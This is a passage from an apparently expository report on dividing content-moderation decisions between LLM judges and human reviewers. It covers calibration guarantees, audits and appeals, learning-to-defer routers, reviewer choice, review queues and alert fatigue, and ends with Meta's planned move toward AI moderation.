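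Even the guarantee about averages is now in doubt. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give a counterexample in which this kind of calibration exceeds its error limit. The running total can fall below 1 as the threshold loosens, then rise above it again. The rule picks the loosest threshold that passes, so it tends to favour one that passed because of a lucky run of correct verdicts. SCOPE uses the same rule, so the counterexample appears to undermine its proof too, although SCOPE's measured averages stayed within the limit. The binomial method avoids the problem by stopping at the first threshold that fails.

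To fix this, Wang and colleagues first use separate data to certify one threshold as safe, then loosen it over only a limited number of further cases. In their question-answering tests, this method kept more answers than the safe threshold alone, but it could certify little when that threshold only narrowly met the limit.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to a panel of models. Each model votes only when its confidence is high enough, and a verdict stands if a strict majority of the panel's members vote for it. Models use different confidence scales, so the method first estimates a suitable threshold for each, then raises or lowers all the thresholds together until the panel meets the limit. Because the method checks the panel's joint verdict against human labels, it counts errors that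 the models share.

A platform should check which cases such a limit covers. Cheng and colleagues limit errors as a share of all cases, including those the panel passes to human reviewers. If the limit is 10% and the panel decides half the cases, up to 20% of its verdicts could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before the model abstains, which might help with unclear posts like the one about "these people". Cases that remain uncertain are supposed to go to a person, but they were excluded from the experiments.

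### What a guarantee leaves out

The main gap for moral cases is the definition of a right answer. If 51 of 100 people judging a post choose "remove" and the model does too, Jung and colleagues count its verdict as a success, just as they would if all 100 had agreed. The model could therefore meet a 90% target while deciding many contested cases alone, as long as it usually picked the slightly larger side.

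Their system did hold back more of the cases that divided people. In a test on chatbot responses, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the cases it decided, compared with 82% on those it held back. But the difference is modest, and the guarantee doesn't require it. SCOPE's tests are even less informative, because Badshah and colleagues removed all the ties, which may have included many of the closest cases.

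A platform can partly close the gap by changing the labels. If it calibrates against one randomly chosen person's label instead of the majority's, the model will be "wrong" about half the time on evenly divided cases. A 10% error limit then implies that at most 20% of the cases left to the model can be evenly divided, whereas majority labels imply no maximum. More directly, the platform can have several people judge each calibration case, mark the contested ones, and count every contested case left to the models as an error. The binomial bound works for any mistake with a yes-or-no answer, but a low limit needs a lot of data. To show at 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of the cases left to the models are contested, the platform needs to check 230 of them and find none contested.

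All these guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. A new slur, an election, a change in the platform's policy or an update to the model can break that assumption. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating on responses from one group of chatbots and judging responses from another, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. Larger changes are riskier. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which guarantees failed when the data changed, unless developers verified them again.

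An overall limit on the error rate can hide a serious problem in one group of posts. If posts in a minority dialect make up 5% of the cases left to the models, the models could be wrong about every one of them and still meet a 10% limit. Some methods give a separate guarantee for each group, but the platform has to decide in advance which groups matter and collect enough labels for each.

### Auditing the cases that nobody reviewed

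The most direct check is to have people review a random sample of the cases that the router did not escalate. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the wide net leaves 7,650 to the models. Suppose reviewers read 300 of these and find none contested. If 1% of the 7,650 were contested, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. The platform can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the 7,650 cases are contested, but that could still be as many as 77 or so.

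If an audit finds no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of cases read gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. Reading 600 cases instead of 300 would lower that limit from about 1% to about 0.5%.

In the example, the wide net misses 50 contested cases. An audit of 300 of the 7,650 cases left to the models would find two of them on average, and about 14% of such audits would find none. If the audit finds two, the best estimate for all 7,650 cases is 51, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 160. The audit therefore estimates how many contested cases were missed, but it doesn't find most of them. To correct the rest, someone has to work out what the discovered cases have in common and then change the router or the policy.

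One reviewer is not enough to tell whether a case is contested. If the reviewer agrees with the models, other people might not, and if the reviewer disagrees, the models may have been wrong. Suppose three people each review every audited case blind. If all three reject the models' verdict, the models have probably made a shared mistake. If the three disagree with each other, the case may be contested, though someone should first check whether carelessness or missing context explains the disagreement.

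Even three reviewers per case will miss some contested cases. When opinion is evenly divided, three randomly chosen reviewers will all give the same verdict 25% of the time. If the audit catches only three-quarters of the contested cases it samples, finding none in 300 cases allows for about 100 contested cases among the 7,650, rather than 77. Using five reviewers cuts the chance of accidental agreement to about 6%, but an audit of 300 cases then requires 1,500 judgments.

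A platform can find more mistakes with the same number of reviews by sampling some groups more heavily, such as four-to-one votes and cases on which the models agreed for similar reasons. The 41 posts that still divided people belong to the second group. The platform then has to weight the results so that the heavily sampled groups do not distort the overall estimate. It should also keep sampling the cases that look safest, because the models may share a blind spot that nobody has thought to look for.

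Regular audits also help when cases change over time. Each audit supplies new human labels, which the platform can use to recalculate the error bound and adjust the threshold. A single audit before launch would provide little information about the models' mistakes on posts written during an election a year later.

### Appeals as a second source

Appeals can reveal mistakes that an audit would probably miss. Suppose the models misjudge ten of the 7,650 posts because they don't recognise a phrase that one small community uses affectionately. A random sample of 300 has about a one-in-three chance of including any of the ten, but one author who appeals and explains the phrase could alert the platform to all ten. Appeals also provide context that no panel member had, such as who "these people" were.

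The person who handles the appeal should read the case afresh. Sending it to another model is a poor substitute because strong models often make the same mistakes.

Appeals find mistakes unevenly because they depend on who complains. An author whose post is removed usually has a clear reason to object, but the target of an abusive post that stays up may never see it, may not know that a model reviewed it, or may not want to draw attention to it. People who distrust the platform or write poorly in its main language may not appeal even when they have a strong case, while an organised group can submit hundreds of appeals about one post.

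This bias can push a platform's thresholds in the wrong direction. Suppose the models wrongly remove 100 posts and wrongly keep another 100. If 30% of the wrongful removals draw an appeal but 3% of the wrongly kept posts draw a complaint, the platform will see 30 mistaken removals and 3 mistaken keeps. It might conclude that its models remove too much and make them more lenient, even though both errors were equally common.

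Appeals are therefore a poor way to estimate how common a mistake is, though they are useful for finding examples. A random audit can correct for some of the bias. If the audit finds similar numbers of wrongly removed and wrongly kept posts, but nearly all appeals concern removals, the platform knows it is getting too few complaints about kept posts. It can then make those complaints easier to file or have reviewers read more of the posts the models kept.

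## Can a router learn which cases people judge better?

Audits and appeals give a platform a record of cases that both a model and a person have judged. Developers can use this record to train the router to decide which cases to escalate to a person, a method called learning to defer. The mathematics is well understood for questions with right answers. The method is harder to apply to contested cases because it needs a right answer to score the model and the person.

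### The loss and the ideal rule

Training a router means minimising a loss, a number that adds up the cost of its decisions. Madras and colleagues added the model's errors on the cases it keeps to the person's errors on the cases it passes on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a version that simply counts mistakes and can include a review cost *c*:

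loss = average of [(1 − *r*) × 1{*v* ≠ *y*} + *r* × (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*)]

Here *y* is the right answer, *v* is the model's verdict and *m* is the person's. The router sets *r* to 1 to defer to the person and 0 to let the model decide. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if false.

The router minimizes loss by deferring to the person when *h* − *p* > *c*, where *p* is the model's chance of being right and *h* is the person's. This is the earlier cost rule for fallible reviewers, except that the router now learns how *h* and *p* vary from case to case.

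Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about the post on "these people", and moderators, who can open the thread, are right about 85% of such posts. An error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is 0.30 if the model decides and 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 if the moderators do, so the router should defer to them. If the post were in a dialect that the moderators knew poorly, their chance of being right might fall to 75%. The expected loss from deferring would then be 0.35, so the model should decide, even though its confidence is the same. A threshold on the model's confidence would treat both posts the same way.

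### "Defer" as one more answer

Developers cannot easily minimise this loss directly. A small adjustment to the model usually changes no verdicts, so the count of mistakes stays the same and gives no hint about which way to adjust. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more answer class. A model that chooses between "keep" and "remove" gets a third output, and its three scores become shares *q* that add up to 1. The loss on each training case is:

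−log *q*(right answer) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log *q*("defer")

The first term is the usual one for training a classifier. The second rewards "defer" only on cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's share settles at its probability of being right divided by 1 + *h*, and the share for "defer" at *h* divided by 1 + *h*. For the example post, ignoring the review cost, that gives 0.70/1.85 = 0.38 for "keep", 0.16 for "remove" and 0.46 for "defer". The router picks the option with the largest share. Every share has the same divisor, so the router defers when *h* is greater than *p*.

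A loss that leads to the ideal rule in this way is called consistent. Mozannar and Sontag show that an extension of Madras and colleagues' original loss is not consistent. On a standard image-recognition test, a model trained with the extended loss learned never to defer.

Training the model and the router together also lets a limited model concentrate on what the person does badly. In one test, the simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

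Joint training had a smaller advantage in content moderation. On 24,783 tweets, with a simulated reviewer who was less reliable on African-American English, joint training reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for separate training and about 89.5% for the model alone.

Adding a fair reviewer can also make a system less fair. The model's rate of flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When a separately trained router divided the tweets between the model and the reviewer, the gap was 45 points.

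### Predicting when the model will fail

Bachar and colleagues trained a simpler router for moderation. It estimates whether a language model's verdict is wrong but ignores the reviewer's ability, so it is closer to selective prediction than to learning to defer. The language model can answer "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "policy unclear". A small statistical model takes the probabilities of these answers and the language model's stated confidence, and learns from labelled cases which combinations predict mistakes.

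On English texts judged by GPT-4o mini, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.84 to 0.93. The published costs imply that the learned router caught about 100 of the test's 150 errors with 148 reviews, while the best simple confidence score caught about 103 with 331.

The financial savings are less certain. The paper puts the cost of the learned router at $38, the simple score at $132 and no review at $127. Correcting for the double counting of errors described earlier raises the first two to about $123 and $219, so at the paper's prices the learned router is only slightly cheaper than no review. Its advantage would be larger if errors were more expensive. If an error cost as much as four reviews, the totals would equal the cost of about 348 reviews for the learned router, 519 for the simple score and 600 for no review.

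On short videos in 12 languages, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

Two of the four answers could help a platform sort its escalations. "Not enough evidence" marks an unclear case, and "policy unclear" points to a rule that needs rewriting. Neither fits when everyone understands both the post and the rule but people disagree about whether the rule is just. The router also has no undisputed label to learn from in such a case.

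### When nobody can supply the right answer

A platform could define the right answer as whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer is then never wrong, so *h* is always 1 and the router defers when 1 − *p* > *c*, where *p* is now the chance that the model matches the reviewer. At a review cost of 0.1, the router defers whenever that chance is below 90%. If reviews were free, it would defer every case on which a mismatch was possible. The extra-answer version gives the same result, because "defer" always gets a share of one half and no other answer can get more. Only the cost keeps cases away from reviewers, and the router learns nothing about which cases they judge well.

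If the majority's verdict counts as the right answer, a reviewer picked at random from the same population gives that answer less often when opinion is more divided. The table below assumes that reviews are free and that the model predicts the majority's verdict fairly well.

| People who choose the more common verdict | Reviewer counted as right | Model counted as right (assumed) | Router's choice |
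|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | Defer |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | Leave to the model |
| 55% | 55% | 70% | Leave to the model |

The router sends people the post they nearly all agree on and leaves the contested ones to the model. This is correct by the standard it learned from, which counts a reviewer on the losing side of a 55–45 split as mistaken.

Scoring the model and the reviewer against one randomly chosen person's verdict does not solve the problem, because a random reviewer cannot beat a model that picks the more common verdict. On the 55–45 post, that model matches the person 55% of the time. A random reviewer matches 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, of the time.

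Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study routers trained on labels from the same people who receive the deferred cases. The router gives more weight to reviewers who match the reviewers' combined verdict. In their example, each reviewer is always right about posts from one group and right half the time about posts from the other. If three-quarters of reviewers are unreliable on the same group, a randomly chosen reviewer is right on 62.5% of that group's posts and 87.5% of the other's. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training of this kind does not narrow the gap. Their example concerns plain errors, but a router trained this way would also give less weight to a minority that disagreed for good reasons.

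### Learning to predict disagreement or a community's verdict

Developers can train a router without right answers by having it predict a fact about people, such as how much they disagree. In Wawer and Chudziak's hate-speech test, the classifier trained on human disagreement had an AUROC barely higher than that of the four untrained categories. But it was trained on only 200 posts, and its inputs included the panel's votes, confidence and similarity scores but not the posts' text. A larger classifier given the text might do better.

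Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, used far more data, with 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. He tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its confidence was no better than chance at finding the quarter of comments that divided raters most, with an AUROC of 0.46. A simple classifier trained on the majority's labels reached 0.70, although it wasn't trained to predict disagreement. The best score, 0.75, came from asking the commercial model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and measuring its uncertainty on each. On a smaller set of 435 comments, however, the six questions beat the model's confidence by only 0.61 to 0.56. Specialised toxicity models did better using their own confidence.

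The most divisive comments are also not necessarily the costliest to automate. In Yadav's cost formula, leaving a comment up costs more as more raters call it toxic, and removing it costs more as fewer do. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment is four times as bad as removing a harmless one. If raters divide evenly, leaving the comment up costs 2.0 and removing it costs 0.5, so the lower cost is 0.5. If only 20% call it toxic, both actions cost 0.8. The costliest comment to automate is therefore one on which 80% of raters agree. In the tests, the commercial model's own confidence was the better guide for cutting costs, even though it could not identify disagreement. Developers therefore have to choose whether the router should learn to find disagreement or to cut costs. Yadav also treats escalation as a transfer of authority to a person, whose decision may not recover any objective truth.

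A router could also learn the verdict of a named community. The question would then be whether, say, a particular forum's moderators would remove a post, rather than whether the post is acceptable, and their past decisions would supply the answer. But a community may not have a single verdict. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities over five years and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Many of these cases involved trolling or other behaviour whose intent was hard to read, so some were probably unclear rather than contested. Such logs would still be useful for training because they show which cases moderators disputed.

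A router can predict each community's verdict, but someone still has to choose whose verdict should apply. The forum where the example post appeared might keep it, while the people it describes might want it removed. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar problem, in which automated moderation does not capture differences in communities' attitudes to reclaimed language.

### Most cases have no human verdict

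On a working platform, reviewers give verdicts only on the cases they receive. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose reviewers do badly on the first few posts in an unfamiliar slang, and the router starts leaving all such posts to the model. If the platform then hires a moderator who is fluent in the slang, the router will not learn that reviewers can now judge these posts better, because it no longer sends them any.

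A random audit breaks the loop by having reviewers read some of the cases left to the models. If they read one in 25, the developers can count each audited case 25 times in training. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which the training records show the results of only some of the available options. The researchers prove that this kind of weighting gives the right estimate on average, provided that the choice of what to observe does not depend on the unseen results. But by their formula, observing one record in 25 makes the variance of an estimated error rate at least 25 times what it would be with every record observed.

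Another remedy is to predict the missing verdicts. Mozannar and Sontag used human labels on 5,000 images to train a model to predict when a person would be wrong, then applied it to 50,000 images without such labels. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for one that estimated the model's and the person's reliability separately. But the 5,000 images were a random sample, and the researchers knew the right answer for all 55,000. A platform whose only human verdicts come from escalated posts has neither a random sample of verdicts nor a set of known right answers.

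Expert verdicts are expensive, so it matters which cases receive them. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates cases on which experts disagree from cases on which the model has too little information to predict their verdicts. The method counts the model's prediction as a few expert labels, then adds the real ones. Suppose the model predicts 80% "keep", and the prediction counts as five labels, four for "keep" and one for "remove". If three experts all choose "remove", the total is four each. An even split has the same entropy whether it is based on eight labels or 80, but a few more labels could easily change the first and would hardly move the second. Lail's score therefore ranks the eight-label case higher for further labelling.

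Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels. Error was the gap between the predicted and actual share of each label. Each rule selected a tenth of the pairs to receive more labels.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Lail's ranking by the model's ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels first | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy | 8.2 |

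Ranking by entropy, a common way to choose cases for escalation, did no better than chance. But labelling the pairs that had the fewest labels did about as well as Lail's method. Lail's planned main test used a slightly different score, whose advantage over entropy was inconclusive.

Lail advises collecting expert labels for cases where the model lacks knowledge, not for cases where people really disagree. That makes sense for training data, since more labels will not end a disagreement. It would be a poor rule for deciding which posts a person should handle. More labels on a post known to divide people evenly would do little to improve the model, but someone still has to decide whether the post stays up.

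### Choosing a reviewer can mean choosing a view

Most platforms have many reviewers, so a router could also learn whom to ask. Under the ideal rule, the router finds the reviewer most likely to be right and defers if that reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the review cost. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends the extra-answer trick by adding one class for each reviewer.

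*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trick works badly with large groups, even when the loss is consistent. If six of eight reviewers are right about a case, the standard loss gives it seven times the usual weight, so training concentrates on easy cases. One proposed repair rewards only the correct reviewer who already has the highest score and lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers. In a simulation, the repaired method never chose a rare specialist for cases that the specialist and another reviewer both got right.

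Their own method separately estimates each reviewer's chance of being right, and in the same simulation it chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. On an image test with 8 to 32 simulated reviewers of overlapping ability, it was the only method that beat the model alone at every group size, though only by about one percentage point. It needs every reviewer's verdict on the training cases, which few platforms would have.

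Protecting specialists matters if only one moderator understands a community's slang. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with information the platform already has, such as which dialects each reviewer writes in. They simulated 40 reviewers, most of whom were weaker on African-American English, and gave the router two suitable reviewers for each dialect. Accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% for randomly chosen committees, but results varied considerably between runs. In an earlier version, described in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021), Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi trained the router to minimise errors on whichever dialect had the higher error rate. With simulated reviewers and known right answers, it reached 98% accuracy overall and nearly the same on both dialects.

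Matching reviewers to posts by dialect helps them understand the posts, but matching by past agreement can also select for reviewers' values because, as *BiasX* (2023) notes, people's identities and beliefs affect what they perceive as toxic. Suppose one moderator removes every harsh post about an unnamed group and another keeps them all. The policy team, whose verdicts train the router, removes 70% of such posts, and nothing in the text predicts which ones. The first moderator agrees with the team 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the router sends every such post to the first, who removes them all, including the 30% that the team would have kept. Although a human makes each removal, the router's choice of moderator determines the outcome.

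More accurate estimates of each reviewer's record would make the router choose the first moderator more reliably. A platform can limit the problem by using learned matching only for skills such as language, then assigning contested posts at random among the reviewers who have those skills. It should also give some posts to several reviewers. If their removal rates on those posts differ widely, the choice of reviewer is affecting the outcome.

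## How many escalated cases can reviewers handle?

The comparison of the narrow and wide nets assumed that the platform had enough reviewers to avoid long queues. Suppose a reviewer can close 10 cases an hour and receives 8. Even with this spare capacity, the average case takes half an hour from arrival to verdict. If 9.5 cases arrive each hour, the average rises to two hours.

These figures come from the simplest model of a queue. One reviewer takes cases in order, cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. If *λ* cases arrive each hour and the reviewer can close *μ*, then:

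average time until closed = 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time until closed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours |

When 10 or more cases arrive per hour, the delay never levels off. It becomes long well below that rate because a reviewer cannot use idle time in a quiet spell to handle six posts that arrive together later.

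Contested posts probably make the delay worse because they take longer to review than obvious false alarms. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the wait before a review begins:

wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c*² measures how much review times vary (it is 1 in the simple model). If nine posts in ten take 3 minutes and the tenth takes 33, the average is still 6 minutes, but *c*² is 2.25. At 8 cases an hour, the wait rises from 24 minutes to 39. At 9.5 cases an hour, it rises from just under two hours to just over three.

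### Converting the nets into hours

Suppose the 10,000 cases in the running example arrive every week, and each reviewer closes 10 an hour for 30 hours a week.

| | Reviews | Hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow net | 775 | 77.5 | 3 |
| Wide net | 2,350 | 235 | 8 |
| Panel router at its tested rates | about 6,400 | about 640 | 22 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 34 |

The eight reviewers on the wide net have 240 hours a week for 235 hours of work. If the share of uncontested posts that the router flags rises from 20% to 21%, the work rises to 244.5 hours, and the backlog grows by 45 posts a week for as long as the change lasts. A new slang term or a model update could easily cause that increase.

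A platform can fix the number of review hours instead of the threshold. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on review time, such as 100 hours a week across all of an institution's examiners. This protects the reviewers, but work above the cap still accumulates. With a cap of 200 hours, the wide net would add 35 hours to the backlog every week. After ten weeks, a new post would wait almost two weeks for a verdict.

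*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) suggests relaxing the limit on the models' errors until the number of abstentions fits the review budget. This keeps the queue short but makes the error limit depend on how many reviewers are working. A platform that had promised its users an error rate of at most 10% would break that promise if it used this method on a busy day.

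### Putting the queue inside the router

A better router accounts for the current queue each time it considers a case. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, developed this idea for social media. They describe existing practice as using two fixed thresholds. The platform removes posts whose estimated harm is above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to human reviewers. On the largest platforms, reviewers can read only a small share of posts. Lykouris and Weng cite figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for Facebook in 2023, which is 4 million posts per reviewer. If each reviewer read 10 posts an hour for 160 hours a month, they could cover one post in 2,500.

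Fixed thresholds don't adjust for how busy reviewers are, and they depend only on a post's average expected harm. Suppose 95 in 100 posts containing some phrase are jokes and the other five are serious threats. The average may look safe, but a reviewer who can tell the jokes from the threats would prevent more harm by checking these posts than by checking borderline posts that are all mildly rude.

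In Lykouris and Weng's model, the machine sees only a post's type, while a reviewer always discovers its true harm or benefit. The machine's verdict applies until a reviewer reverses it, so the cost of a mistake grows with every hour that the post waits. Each post also has a lifetime, after which nobody reads it and a review can no longer help. Their rule escalates a post when:

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

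*r* is the expected harm per hour of leaving the post to the machine, *ℓ* is the number of hours people will read the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The platform chooses *β*, which sets how long a queue it will tolerate. If *r* is 0.2, *ℓ* is 100 hours and *β* is 0.5, the router escalates the post only if no more than 10 posts of the same type are waiting. If *ℓ* is only 20 hours and the other values stay the same, the limit is 2.

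Lykouris and Weng prove that the extra loss under their rule grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays visible. Under rules that ignore congestion, it generally grows in direct proportion to that time. If posts stay visible four times as long, the extra loss quadruples under such a rule, while the bound for theirs only doubles. In their simulation, the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two. Their rule performed almost as well as an ideal benchmark and much better than all five alternatives, including one that used advance information about arrival rates and staffing levels but not the state of the actual queue.

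A second simulation shows how a queue can also stop the machine from learning. Posts of one type arrived first and filled the queue. A simpler version of the rule always sent reviewers to the longer queue, so they never saw a post of the second type. The machine therefore could not learn to remove posts of that type, even though 95% of them were harmful. Lykouris and Weng fix this with a separate, high-priority queue for the posts whose verdicts the machine would learn most from. This queue holds only one post at a time, so it cannot use up the reviewers' time.

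### A threshold that falls as the backlog grows

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Questions arrive one at a time, and the router has access to the language model's confidence. How often the language model is right at each confidence level is unknown at first and can be estimated only from completed expert reviews. The paper assumes that experts are always correct and that the costs of an error, a review and a period of waiting are known. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a similar system in customer service, where a chatbot passes some tasks to human agents.

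Under the resulting rule, the router escalates a case when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − *M*/*e*, where *e* is the cost of an error. This is the earlier cost rule with *M* in place of the cost of a review. *M* includes that cost and the delay that one more case would cause for later ones. As the backlog grows, *M* rises and the threshold falls. When the queue is full, the router escalates nothing.

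In one simulation, the penalty for an error was eight times the penalty for a review, so the confidence threshold for escalating a case would be 87.5% if experts were always available. The threshold was far lower when experts worked more slowly.

| Chance that the experts finish a waiting case in each period | Average threshold | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% | 99.4% |
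| 80% | 76% | 96.0% |
| 60% | 66% | 90.7% |
| 40% | 51% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 27% | 77.1% |

Every row used the same model and the same penalty for an error. With the slowest experts, the router typically accepted answers that had only a 30% chance of being right, because sending them to an expert would have delayed too many other cases.

Two rules that ignored the backlog did worse. On medical exam questions answered by a small model, Qwen3-4B, with experts at the slowest of these speeds, they kept the queue full 41% to 56% of the time. They fell short of the best possible policy by more than 200 times as much as the best rule that accounted for the backlog. Accounting for the backlog gave no advantage when experts answered immediately. It gave only a small one on school mathematics problems, where the same model was right about 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert.

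The router also has to use pessimistic accuracy estimates for confidence levels it has seldom checked. On the medical questions, the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed. A version that used running averages instead could classify a confidence level as safe too early, and then it no longer received the reviews that would have corrected the mistake. Its extra cost was about 22 times that of the pessimistic version.

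Both papers assume that reviewers find the right answer, but a contested case may not have one. The queue can still affect the earlier rule for contested cases. If missing a contested case is as bad as doing ten reviews, a backlog that triples *M* raises the threshold for escalation from a 10% to a 30% chance that the case is contested.

Escalating fewer cases when the queue is long saves time but raises a fairness problem. Whether a person judges a post depends on when it was written. The same post about "these people" might go to a human reviewer on a quiet Tuesday but be decided by a model on election night. Elections probably also produce more such posts, so the router would reduce human review when more cases needed it. A platform that uses a moving threshold should at least list the cases it would have escalated on a normal day, so that reviewers can work through them, or a random sample,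 once the queue is shorter.

### What a flood of false alarms does to attention

In the queueing models above, a reviewer's judgment is always equally good. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, longer reviews catch more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last. When other work is waiting, the best response is to check fewer of the machine's outputs and spend less time on each one checked, so even a conscientious team would check less carefully as its backlog grew. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result mathematically and did not observe any reviewers.

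The missed errors can then add to the queue. Suppose a moderator needs 6 minutes to judge a post unaided and 4 minutes with the panel's reasons. If one in ten assisted verdicts leads to an appeal that takes 25 minutes, the average rises to 6.5 minutes per post, which is longer than judging unaided.

Evidence about real people comes mainly from hospitals, where software warns doctors and nurses about drug interactions, allergies and doses. Staff override most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports a median override rate of 87% for drug-interaction alerts, ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. The fear is that staff come to override warnings out of habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* puts it, and also miss the ones that matter.

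High alert volume seems to contribute to lower vigilance. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. But the study relied partly on nurses' own accounts and compared different nurses at one point in time, so busier or more demanding wards could explain some of the difference.

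An override is also poor evidence of inattention. It may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision, according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 blood pressure alerts (60%), but the reason they chose most often was that they would measure the patient's blood pressure again. Others said they would check the patient's chart or talk to the patient.

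*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings overall. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a drug before and, by the paper's counts, about 4% for everyone else. Clinicians dismissing alerts out of habit would have overridden them at similar rates in both groups.

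These findings apply only partly to moderation. An alert interrupts a doctor who is busy with something else, whereas judging posts is the moderator's job. A moderator also cannot dismiss a post with a click, though approving the panel's majority verdict without thought would have much the same effect.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital alert system in which 92% of alerts were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system, and a more selective version produced 75% fewer alerts and was better received. The proportion of false alarms would be comparable in the running example, at about 93% of reviews at the panel router's tested rates and about 81% under the wide net.

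False alarms take up reviewers' time, and they may also dull reviewers' attention to the contested posts. Suppose reviewers give proper thought to 90% of the contested posts they receive under the narrow net but only 60% under the wide one. Both nets would then produce 270 careful judgments (90% of 300 and 60% of 450), so the platform would pay for 1,575 extra reviews under the wide net without getting any more careful judgments. Nobody has measured these percentages for moderators, but a platform could estimate them by mixing posts with known answers into the queue and comparing reviewers' results in busy and quiet weeks.

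### The cases left for people

Automating the easy cases also raises the average time that each remaining case takes. Suppose that out of 100 posts, 90 need 3 minutes each and 10 need 33 minutes each, for a total of 10 hours. If the models take over half of the quick ones, the number of posts falls by 45% but the work falls by only 22.5%. The average review then takes about 8.5 minutes, so a reviewer finishes about 7 posts an hour instead of 10. Keeping the old hourly target would pressure reviewers to rush the cases that need the most thought.

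Whether the material left for reviewers is also more distressing depends on the router. A router that escalates only disagreements should leave the most obviously horrific posts to the models, since they would all remove them. Reviewers would still see those posts, with fewer harmless ones in between, if the router also escalated every high-risk case, as Wawer and Chudziak's refined scheme does.

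Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, expects its moderators to benefit from AI taking over some reviews. Its March announcement lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the work better suited to AI (Meta, 2026). The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also says AI could spare reviewers some psychological harm, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Neither document gives data on moderators' health. Even if moderators see less gore, they may find it tiring to spend whole shifts on disputes where any verdict will anger someone, and counting graphic images would not measure that fatigue.

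### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta's plan is the largest current test of how few cases can be left to human reviewers. In March, Meta said it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, each once it consistently outperformed existing methods. It also said it would rely less on outside moderation companies. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

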